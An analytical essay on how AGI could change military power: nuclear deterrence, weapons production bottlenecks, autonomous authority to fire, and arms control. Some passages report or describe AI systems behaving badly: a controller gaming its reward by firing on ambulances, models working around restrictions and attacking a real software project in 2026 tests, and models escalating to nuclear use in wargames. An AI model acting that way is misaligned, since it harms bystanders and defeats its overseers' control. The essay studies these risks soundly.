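A country may act on the fear of a disarming strike even if the strike is impossible. In 2017, RAND held workshops on this problem with experts on nuclear security and AI. The experts warned that if AI improved one country's ability to target another's nuclear weapons, the threatened country might build more weapons or even consider striking first, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018).

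Several of the likely responses would protect a country's second-strike force but raise the risk of an accidental launch, even if no attack ever came. A country that feared for its launchers might drive them faster and keep them on the road longer. If it feared for its command network, it might let lower-ranking officers decide when to fire. If it expected to lose its missiles on the ground, it might rely more on launch on warning, which leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real.

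Conventional war could raise the same fears. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) uses "entanglement" for the danger that AI-enabled conventional forces create nuclear risks. Some Chinese mobile missiles can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If American forces used software to hunt the conventionally armed ones during a war over Taiwan, China could not rule out that it was also losing its nuclear deterrent. The report adds that the risk depends on the role people play, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure and whether AI favours attack or defence.

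Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make countries quick to fire. Deception would make this worse because it is hard for a nervous opponent to confirm that well-hidden forces are not preparing to attack.

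Analysts disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be safer. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows how capable the other's AI is, so reaching AGI sooner and more openly could be safer. Miles Brundage answers in the same volume that racing makes companies and governments careless about safety. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which seems unlikely for software that searches for submarines, because a country that revealed how well its software worked would help its rivals hide their submarines.

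Governments can reduce the danger without settling how powerful AGI will be. Lalwani recommends that they check their nuclear systems for flaws that AI could exploit, keep communication channels with their rivals open and avoid describing AGI as a wonder weapon. Describing AGI this way might help win funding at home, but a rival could take it as a warning that its own deterrent was about to fail.

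## Designing and producing weapons faster

During the war with Iran, the United States fired interceptors much faster than its factories could replace them. A state with AGI could try to close such a gap by designing cheaper weapons and running its factories better. AGI would speed up the calculating, drawing and programming in both jobs, but would do less to shorten the time it takes to cut metal, fly prototypes and get permission.

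### From an idea to a weapon in service

Suppose a government wants a new interceptor missile and expects to have it in service in five years. Officers and engineers begin with a concept that sets the missile's range, speed and price. An AGI could compare thousands of combinations overnight, but the legislature may still vote on the budget only once a year. The engineers then design the missile and write its software. An AGI could do almost all of this work, and it could calculate heat, airflow and stress for far more shapes than a human team could.

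A prototype needs real parts, and machine tools take just as long to cut a part designed by an AGI as one designed by a person. Test flights need an area of land or sea that the military keeps clear, and engineers have to examine the results of one flight before they risk the next missile. Mass production needs a factory, trained workers and a supply of explosives and rocket motors. Few plants make explosives or rocket motors, and safety rules limit how quickly those plants can expand. Finally, crews have to learn to use the missile, and their units need launchers and spare parts.

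The table divides the 60 months between thinking and everything else. The numbers are illustrative. In the last column, AGI does the thinking ten times faster.

| Step | Thinking (months) | Everything else (months) | Total with AGI (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 6 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Design | 13 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Software | 8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Prototype | 3 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Testing | 3 | 6 | 6.3 |
| Factory | 2 | 6 | 6.2 |
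| Training and fielding | 1 | 3 | 3.1 |
| Whole programme | 36 | 24 | 27.6 |

The programme still takes 27.6 months. Thinking falls from 60 per cent of the original schedule to 13 per cent of the new one.

Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who explained in the 1960s why adding processors speeds up a computer less than one might expect. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

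1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.6 and s = 10, the programme speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. Even if thinking took no time, the factor would be only 2.5 and the programme would take two years. Making the AGI ten times faster again would save just over three months, while cutting the time spent on everything else by a fifth would save almost five.

The calculation assumes that each step starts when the previous one ends. In practice a state can build the factory while it is still testing the missile, at the risk of having to rebuild part of the factory. An AGI could reduce that risk by finding design faults earlier. The calculation also doesn't measure the missile's quality. A state might prefer to have its AGI spend the full 36 months on a much better design.

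### Shortening the other 40 per cent

AGI might also reduce the physical work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI could speed up science and industry, predicts that simulations will replace many experiments in fields such as materials science and robotics. Researchers would also choose the remaining experiments more carefully, because AI could do the equivalent of millions of years of human work to plan them and analyse the data.

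In the paper's model, unlike in Amdahl's law, thinking can replace physical work, though with diminishing returns. Research effort is proportional to C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is the amount of thinking and P is the amount of physical labour and equipment. The exponent 0.7 comes from labour's share of spending on research and development. If P stays the same, a tenfold increase in C raises effort about fivefold, and a thousandfold increase raises it about 126-fold. Progress grows more slowly than effort, because researchers duplicate one another's work and find the easy ideas first, but the model has no fixed ceiling like the factor of 2.5 above.

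Experience with nuclear weapons partly supports both views. After 1992 the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests and relied on simulations to check that its warheads would still work. But those simulations drew on data from more than 1,000 earlier tests, and engineers used them mainly to maintain old designs. Engineers would have less data for a new missile. Simulation might cut its test flights from twenty to five, but an army would still want those five to reveal anything important the simulation had left out, such as how a seal behaves in extreme cold, before it used the missile in battle.

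The paper also points out that overall scientific progress does not depend on the slowest field, so rapid advances in mathematics could make up for slow ones in medicine. A missile, however, needs both its rocket motor and its software, so it can't be finished until its slowest part is ready.

Robots could eventually speed up factory construction, but they were far from ready in 2025, when the paper compared their general dexterity to that of "an extremely drunk person". The paper estimates that a high-tech factory takes about one to three years to build, excluding permits, though Tesla built one in Shanghai in ten months. In one of the paper's examples, an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years. If three quarters of such factories are making copies at any time, their number doubles about every two and a half years. There would be 16 times as many after ten years, but a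 state that started on the first day of a war would gain almost nothing in the first year.

Armies can shorten some delays without robots or AGI. Ukrainian combat units can choose drones in an online state marketplace, and items in stock reach them in nine days on average, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026). An army that needs a year to approve a purchase could gain more by changing its purchasing rules than by buying a better AI.

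### A wonder weapon made of software

A purely digital weapon could avoid most of these delays because copying it needs no factory. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND list five security problems that AGI could create, the first being "wonder weapons" that appear suddenly and give their first owner a decisive advantage. In his testimony to the US Senate, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company's next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of humans. Such a model might exploit so many flaws in an enemy's computer defences that the enemy could not retaliate with its own cyberattack. Mitre calls this a "splendid first cyber strike", adapting a term from nuclear strategy.

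Under Amdahl's law, AGI would speed up the development of a cyberattack more than most weapons programmes, because almost all of the work is thinking. But isolated networks and the inability to rehearse would be obstacles, as they are for an attack on nuclear command systems. Once the attacker has used a flaw, the defender can look for it and repair it. A defender with a similar AI might already have repaired it.

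In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025), a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, objects to comparing AGI with a wonder weapon. Dumbacher classes AGI as an information technology, like electricity or the first digital computers, and argues that it would have a military effect only after someone had integrated it with hardware or infrastructure, such as a fighter jet or a pipeline. Dumbacher also expects opponents to respond, and gives the example of fibre-optic cables used against jamming in Ukraine.

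Mitre's and Dumbacher's positions are closer than they seem. Mitre claims that AGI might suddenly produce a weapon, not that AGI is itself one. Dumbacher is right that a new missile would need extensive engineering, but a cyberattack runs on hardware that the enemy has already built and connected. A sudden breakthrough is therefore much more likely in software than in missiles or aircraft.

AGI could also improve weapons already in service. If it wrote better guidance or coordination software for a million existing drones, their owner could install it within days, provided the drones' computers could run it and a few test flights went well. Mitre advises the US government to look for military uses of AGI by giving operators access to the technology and enough computing power to experiment with it properly.

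### Faster AI research in 2026

AI research provides some of the best evidence of how much AI can speed up technical work. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. It reviewed internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

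*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes models from other companies.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check METR's finding. Rival governments may also struggle to judge how far ahead a country is. Later in November, METR's researchers found that the relevant abilities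 of public models were becoming harder to measure even as they improved rapidly (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

Software research suits AI well because the experiments run on computers, a failed one destroys nothing, and a program can often score the result. If AI has doubled the pace of software research, it has probably sped up missile development by less so far. AGI would do more of the thinking than the models of 2026 can, but the missile programme in the example would still need most of its 24 months of other work.

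### Drones by the million, missiles by the hundred

Ukraine has greatly expanded its drone production without AGI. It made more than 4 million drones in 2025 and planned to make over 7 million in 2026, according to defence ministry figures in Wall (2026), *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*. In July, Zelenskyy said the country was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Independent analysts cited by TechRadar expected only 5 or 6 million in 2026. Ukraine reportedly procured nine million drones for that year.

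The disagreement arises partly because some officials count what factories could make and others count orders or deliveries. In June 2025 the defence minister, Rustem Umerov, said that Ukrainian companies could make 4 million drones a year and that the army had already received up to 1.5 million (The Kyiv Independent, *Ukrainian manufacturers able to produce 4 million drones per year, Umerov says*, 2025). But Defense One's *Ukraine’s milestone shows drones prevent defeat, but don’t secure victory* (2025) reports that in September the ministry said it had delivered just over one million drones to military units since January and expected to reach two million by the end of the year. The two delivery counts probably cover different purchases. If the lower one is roughly complete, Ukrainian factories could have made about twice as many drones in 2025 as the ministry expected to deliver.

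This suggests that money and orders limited production more than engineering did. Ukraine contracted for about $8 billion worth of drones in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. By October its procurement agency had ordered four times as many drones as in all of 2025, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua. Deliveries of FPV drones, small attack drones that pilots steer by video, had grown to almost 3.7 times the previous level. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the ministry attributes the growth to support from foreign partners and a larger defence industry.

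FPV drones are also easy to make. More than 160 Ukrainian companies produce them and together could make over 8 million a year, according to Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026). Firms can assemble them largely from commercial parts and, if a design fails, build a different one the following week.

Advanced missiles are much harder to make in large numbers. Lockheed Martin made about 600 PAC-3s, the most advanced Patriot missile, in 2025. Ukraine used about 700 in four months of the following winter, according to Just Security. At that rate it would need 2,100 a year, three and a half times Lockheed's 2025 output, and other countries want the missile too. In September 2026 Ukraine was signing contracts for about 1,000 Patriot missiles (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Signs Contract for About 1,000 Missiles for the Patriot System*, 2026). If all were PAC-3s,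 making them would take 20 months at the 2025 rate. Ukrainian companies, by contrast, made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, according to the council's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), though these cannot stop ballistic missiles.

AGI might help most by redesigning missiles so that more factories can make them. If only one company makes a certain part, for example, an AGI could look for a design that uses a part several companies make. Each redesign would need new tests, because a missile that has to hit a falling warhead has little room for error. Testing would delay the gains in production, so a state would have to begin well before the war in which it needed the missiles.

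### American orders and Chinese parts

The United States buys far fewer drones than Ukraine uses. The US Army was buying about 50,000 a year in late 2025, and the Pentagon's target is 340,000 small attack drones by 2027. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, according to the Hoover Institution. At that rate, 50,000 drones would last less than six days and 340,000 about 38 days.

American drones are also expensive. *How to Lose the Drone War* puts the Air Force's planned uncrewed fighters at $15 million to $20 million each and a much smaller Army attack drone at $70,000 to $170,000. At $100,000 each, the Pentagon's target of 340,000 drones would cost $34 billion, so it can reach that target only with much cheaper models. AGI could help design them, but Ukrainian engineers have already designed such drones without it.

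The Pentagon has tried to move faster before. Its Replicator programme, announced in August 2023 mainly to offset China's numerical advantage, delivered hundreds instead of thousands of autonomous systems by the deadline. According to the Wall Street Journal, some of the systems were unreliable, others were too expensive or too slow to manufacture in the planned quantities, and the Pentagon struggled to find software that could control different types together. AGI could have helped with the software and perhaps with the reliability. It would have helped less with the slow manufacturing, because companies rarely build a large factory before they have a large order.

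Osburg and colleagues conclude that, besides buying the drones, the Pentagon would have to make coordinated changes to its doctrine, organisation, training, personnel and facilities to use them well.

China dominates the production of many drone parts, including small motors, the rare-earth magnets inside them, and batteries. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker, which then had to ration batteries to one per drone. An AGI could look for other suppliers or design a motor that uses different magnets, but somebody would still have to open the mines, refineries and battery plants. Until then, China could slow an American drone programme by stopping exports.

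Countries can share weapon designs more easily than they can move factories. Britain has agreed to manufacture Ukrainian-designed interceptor drones, and Germany will help mass-produce other Ukrainian models, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. If AGI made good designs plentiful, a country with spare factories would become a more valuable ally than one with clever engineers.

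### Which states would gain most

The same AGI would speed up weapons development more in a state with stronger industry. Suppose two states each need three years of thinking to develop a missile. The state with weaker industry needs two more years for everything else, while the other needs only one because it has idle machine tools, its own suppliers and quick approvals. If AGI makes the thinking ten times faster, the first state's total falls from five years to 2.3, making it 2.2 times as fast, and the second's falls from four years to 1.3, making it 3.1 times as fast. A state with strong industry but too few good engineers would gain even more, because AGI would supply the engineering it lacked.

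By this reasoning, AGI would probably raise China's military potential the most, if China had a model about as good as the best American one. China has the world's largest drone industry and makes many of the parts that other countries' drones need. The United States has the leading AI companies, and its largest gains would be in cyberattack and in better software for the weapons it already has. To gain as much in new hardware, it would need more factories and its own supply of parts.

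Russia and Ukraine could also turn new designs into weapons quickly, because their factories are already working for the war and their armies can try out a new drone at the front within days. But both depend on imported electronics, and Ukraine also depends on foreign money. A small, rich state with excellent computers and no arms industry could use AGI to build dangerous cyberweapons, but it would still have to buy its missiles abroad.

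## Giving AGI the authority to fire

A state with AGI and the factories to arm it would still have to decide whether the AGI could attack without human approval. Getting approval takes time and a working communications link, and an enemy will try to deny the state both. If the AGI can attack without approval, the state depends on a system whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. Human approval doesn't guarantee good judgement either, since people apparently approved the strike on the school in Minab.

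### The case for removing people

James Lacey, a professor at the US Marine Corps War College, argues in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that any force that keeps humans in or on the loop will lose to one that does not. He imagines a war between two forces that both have AGI. In the first seconds, software agents attack each other's networks and satellites, and millions of cheap drones follow. Some drones are sent only to be shot down and report what hit them, so that the next wave can attack it. If one side pauses for human review, the other keeps going, and the situation has changed by the time the reviewer answers.

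Officers would still write the commander's intent, the statement of what an operation is meant to achieve. Lacey expects it to run to tens of thousands of pages and to be the last order that people give in the opening battle. Agents would interpret it at every level, and higher-ranking agents could overrule lower ones.

His case is stronger because human approval is often superficial. He cites reports that Israeli commanders in Gaza had only 20 seconds to decide on each target the Lavender system identified. A 20-second check slows an attack without adding much judgement.

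But one of Lacey's own examples suggests a faster form of human control, in which a person approves targets instead of individual attacks. He describes a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets, in which agents reassign the survivors after each loss. If a person spent 30 seconds approving each drone's attack, the approvals would take 83 hours. Approving the ten targets would take five minutes, and the person could do it while the swarm was on its way. The software could then move drones between approved targets as often as needed. Human control would slow the attack mainly when the drones have to attack targets that nobody foresaw.

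A slower force can also make up for some of the delay by having more units. If approvals halve the rate at which its units destroy the enemy's, Lanchester's square law implies that it needs 41 per cent more units to be as strong as before. If approvals cut the rate to a tenth, it needs more than three times as many units as before. A state with enough factories might be willing to build 41 per cent more units, but probably not to triple its force. Extra units help less in an exchange of missiles, where striking first matters more.

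Lacey also writes that the cycle of observing, deciding and acting will shrink to microseconds. In one microsecond, a warhead falling at two kilometres a second moves two millimetres. Deciding and acting in microseconds is useful when computers attack other computers, where nobody could approve each action, but not for drones that need ten minutes to reach their targets.

He concedes that people should keep the decision to start a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war before. However, he would let forces defend themselves without authorisation if an enemy attacked first, and software would then have to decide whether an attack had begun. If each of two rival forces had a 1 per cent chance a year of mistaking something else for an attack, the chance of at least one such mistake in 20 years would be 33 per cent. In his scenario the response includes massive attacks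 on the enemy's systems, so one mistake could start a war without a human decision.

Lacey also accepts that the opening battle might not decide the war. The loser could refuse to give up, both sides could run out of drones and missiles, and soldiers would then have to fight on the ground. A state that lost the first exchange because it kept people in control could then still win the war. That weakens his claim that such a state is bound to lose, though less so for an island that an invader could take in the opening battle.

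### Seconds, minutes and hours

How much a military loses by requiring human approval depends on how long the opportunity to fire lasts. The table assumes that a person needs 30 seconds to check a target and approve the shot. The times in the first two rows are based on a ship's radar 20 metres above the water, which first detects a missile flying at a height of five metres when the missile is about 28 kilometres away.

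| Decision | Time available | Share taken by a 30-second approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ship stops a missile flying at 1 km per second | 28 seconds | More than all of it |
| Ship stops a missile flying at 880 km/h | 115 seconds | 26% |
| City stops a jet-powered drone flying at 500 km/h, detected 50 km away | 6 minutes | 8% |
| Drone attacks a truck that will stay for an hour | 60 minutes | 1% |

The defender has less time than this, because its interceptor also needs time to reach the target. Navies therefore gave up approving each shot, and since the 1980s American warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. The captain decides when to switch them on, which keeps a person responsible without slowing the gun. The risk to bystanders is fairly low, because few civilian objects fly towards a warship at a kilometre a second.

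Even so, defensive systems make fatal mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the Patriot crew fired with little time to check the classification. An AGI might have compared the radar track with the flight plans of friendly aircraft faster than the crew could, so it could be safer than a hurried person in this kind of engagement.

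A military gains little by letting AGI strike a bridge or a headquarters without human approval, because a commander can approve the strike before the drone takes off. It gains much more against a launcher that moves every half hour and is protected by jamming, because the drone cannot reach the commander and has to find the target alone or leave it.

The military case for giving AGI the authority to fire is strongest for defence against fast missiles and for hunting moving targets beyond the reach of radio. Hunting moving targets is much more dangerous for civilians, because a drone searching for a launcher along a public road has to distinguish it from lorries and buses, and nobody can correct the drone's mistakes while it is out of radio contact.

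### How an AGI controller could fail

The simplest failure is that the controller misreads its orders. If it is told to stop enemy vehicles from crossing a river, it might destroy a bridge that its own army needs the next morning. A human officer would probably know to spare the bridge, or would ask. Longer orders can cover more such cases, but they also contain more contradictions. A plan with 10,000 instructions has about 50 million pairs that could conflict. An AGI could help officers find these conflicts before the war, and Lacey proposes testing plans in thousands of simulations. But the simulations would cover only situations that a person had thought of or a program had generated.

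A controller can also understand its orders and still pursue the wrong goal if its training rewarded a measurable substitute for what its owner wants. Suppose developers score a controller on how many convoys arrive undamaged. It might learn to fire on every vehicle that comes near the road, including ambulances. It would score very well, and developers would discover the problem only by checking what it had shot at. They can add a penalty for hitting ambulances, but only if they have thought of that case.

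The enemy will try to make the controller fail. It can disguise targets or plant false reports. It might do better to take over the controller by forging orders, bribing an insider or exploiting a software flaw. In Lacey's hierarchy, an enemy who captured one high-ranking agent could command everything beneath it. A human army has no equivalent weakness, because troops would question or refuse a general's sudden order to attack their own capital. Removing a weapon's radio link protects it from forged orders but also prevents its owner from recalling it.

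Identical copies can also fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 drones has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a certain ambulance design for a military truck. If their errors are independent, about ten drones will make the mistake. If they all run the same model and the mistake comes from the model, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them makes it and a 1 per cent chance that they all do. The average is ten in both cases, but in the second all 1,000 drones could fire on ambulances before anybody reacts. An army could reduce the danger by using several different models, but it would have to do more testing and would lose some coordination.

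Testing can limit these risks only so far. If a controller's chance of a serious error in one attack is p, the chance that n tests reveal none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent shows that after n tests without an error, the controller's owner can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be one in 1,000, which would mean about ten serious errors in 10,000 attacks. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million error-free tests, all as realistic as war. These figures also assume that the controller does not change. Lacey expects an AGI to reprogram itself repeatedly during the first day of fighting, in which case the version in command that evening would be untested.

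General models acted outside their instructions in 2026. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model had attacked a real software project during a test. When asked separately, the model often answered that such attacks would be harmful.

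These cases apply only partly to weapons. The models had wide access to the internet, and some of the testers had switched safeguards off. A weapons controller could be limited to a short list of permitted actions, with separate, simpler software blocking the rest. The institute also found that newer models attacked less. But nobody was trying to provoke the models on those websites, whereas an opponent at war would look for ways to make a controller misbehave. The evidence doesn't provide an error rate for weapons, but it does show that written instructions alone do not reliably constrain a general model, and that asking a model what it thinks is right is a poor test of what it will do.

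### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers also had language models play national leaders in two 2024 studies, using models that are now obsolete. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive.

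*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which have also since been surpassed. The models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced its own action and then chose its real one, which was allowed to differ from the one it had announced. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

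In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 per cent, the players reached the level of threatening a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
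| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks in Payne's study that had a recorded response.

The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline matters most for anyone who has to certify a controller. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost to every rival, but with one, it used them every time and won six of its eight games against the other models. A tester who had watched only games without a deadline would have judged it cautious. Its opponents made the same mistake, and Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would show restraint just before losing to it.

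One good reason not to read these rates as forecasts is that the game sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, to represent accidents. This rule caused two of the three cases in which a player reached all-out nuclear war, and GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war itself. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 such accidents and objects that the published totals include them. The objection is fair, but the accidents affected only about 7 per cent of roughly 650 moves. They could hardly account for nuclear use in 95 per cent of games unless a few early accidents set off much of the later escalation. That is possible, because the opponent could not tell an accident from an attack.

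The design of the game may matter more. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame run at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Two nuclear-armed states had a border dispute, and the models playing them wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The models found ways out of the crisis, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they cannot say whether the goal, the free choice of moves or something else explains the difference from Payne's results.

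In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) look for the cause in the training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat. Panda and Reddie add that games between models provide evidence about models but hardly any about how human leaders would behave.

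Small changes in wording also affect the results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in a fictional contest over a resource called "oranium" and varied only the wording of the prompt. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) notes that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English, and that in other research, rerunning the same prompt changed the decision.

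Payne does not present his results as a forecast of machines launching missiles. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He is more concerned about the models that armed forces already use to advise human strategists.

Some of these objections make the results more worrying when a model controls weapons. If League and Dawson are right that an explicit goal causes the escalation, the orders are to blame rather than the model, but an armed force will always give a controller a goal, and often a deadline. League and Dawson also ran Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. The model was apparently repeating history instead of responding to the situation, and in a real crisis it would face a situation it had never read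 about.

### American policy and the UN talks

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, and its senior review exempts some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The directive therefore barely slows the United States where seconds matter most. The review mainly delays new offensive weapons before a war. The Pentagon can also relax the directive without asking Congress or any other country, because it is the Pentagon's own rule.

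No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement with 128 member states. On 21 November 2026, its review conference in Geneva ended without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single state can block them. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

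The conference instead told a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after that whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Jurist reports that campaigners count 98 states that support such rules or are open to negotiating them.

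Those 98 states could write a treaty without the United States, Russia or China, as other governments did for landmines in 1997. It would put moral pressure on the countries outside it but would mainly restrict armies that are unlikely to have AGI first. If the major powers did join a treaty that required human approval of every target, they would give up the advantage of hunting moving targets when jamming cuts the link to human operators. They would keep nearly all the gains AGI could bring in intelligence, planning, logistics and weapons design. They would give up even less under a treaty that banned only autonomous attacks on people, because missile defences fire at machines and could stay autonomous.

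### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China moved closer that same week, though mostly in what they said. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

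The first commitment covers any military decision, which would include a drone's choice of truck, while the second covers only "major" actions, a term nobody has defined. Bessent then gave a third version, in which no major operation may begin without a human involved. A force organised as Lacey proposes could satisfy this version even if AGI chose every target afterwards, because a person would give the order to start.

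Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China did say in its account of the meeting that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase broad enough to fit almost any arrangement.

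The two governments had agreed in writing to more modest steps in September. According to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026), their statements after a summit in Washington said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries. They also planned to hold talks on AI in November. The channel does not limit any weapon, so neither side gives up a military advantage by setting it up. But if an American drone attacked a Chinese ship by mistake, the channel could help Washington explain the mistake before China fired back.

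Nuclear weapons are the one area with a clearer written statement. According to the White House's account of their November 2024 meeting, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state gives up little by keeping that control if its second-strike force can survive an attack, because its leaders do not have to decide within seconds.

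### Why compliance is hard to check

Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it needs human approval to fire, and its owner can change that setting overnight. An inspector who read the code would learn only what was on that drone that day, and few armies would show a rival the software that guides their weapons. Records of past approvals would help if they were genuine, but the army under inspection would keep those records and could falsify them.

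Wreckage sometimes provides better evidence, as the missing antenna did in Zaporizhzhia. But a drone with an antenna may still have chosen its target on its own, and a person who approved 200 targets in a minute would leave the same traces as a person who studied each one.

Each side also has a reason to suspect the other. A state could obey the rule in peacetime, when obeying is no military disadvantage, and prepare software that drops it on the first day of a war. Its rival, expecting this, would prepare the same software. Both would then be ready to fight without people in control, though neither would have broken the agreement yet.

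Rules about things people can observe would be easier to enforce. States could agree to keep armed autonomous drones out of certain waters, or to fit long-range drones with a receiver for recall signals. Investigators could look for the receiver in the wreckage. States could also exempt missile defence, so that no crew had to choose between obeying the rule and saving a ship. A ban on sending drones into cities without a link to a human operator would be simple to state, and after an attack investigators could at least check the debris for an antenna.

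## Whether a lead in AGI would open a generational gap

A state with AGI, if no agreement restrained it, could use the technology for intelligence, planning, guidance, coordination and weapons design all at once. Some strategists conclude that such a state would be a military generation ahead of its rivals. This is a strong claim, because a generational gap means that the weaker force cannot seriously contest a conventional battle, as most losing armies can.

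### The argument for a gap

The argument has five premises:

1. AGI improves every step of the kill chain.
2. The improvements multiply one another.
3. The lead lasts long enough for the state to field weapons that use it.
4. Rivals cannot offset the advantage, by copying it or in any other way.
5. Winning battles brings the political results the state wants.

If each of the five premises had a 70 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be only 17 per cent. They are not independent, however, because a very large lead in AI, which the argument's advocates expect, would make several of them more likely at once.

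Some of these advocates are Chinese. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, published in the military newspaper PLA Daily, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng (2025) argued that AGI would disrupt war far more than mechanisation or information technology did. Both work at the National Defence University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu, who held the rank of major general, designed the Chinese military's first large-scale computer wargaming system.

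Their article responds to the view that large AI models are only "enabling", the Chinese economic policy term for technology that improves what already exists. On that view, AI makes current weapons smarter but cannot cause a military revolution, and it may disappoint its supporters as cyberweapons did. Rong and Hu reply that AGI would react much faster than people, know much more and, above all, speed up science and technology. They add that it would give autonomous weapons the speed and numbers to make attack easy and defence hard. They want China to prepare for a surprise attack by an enemy with AGI.

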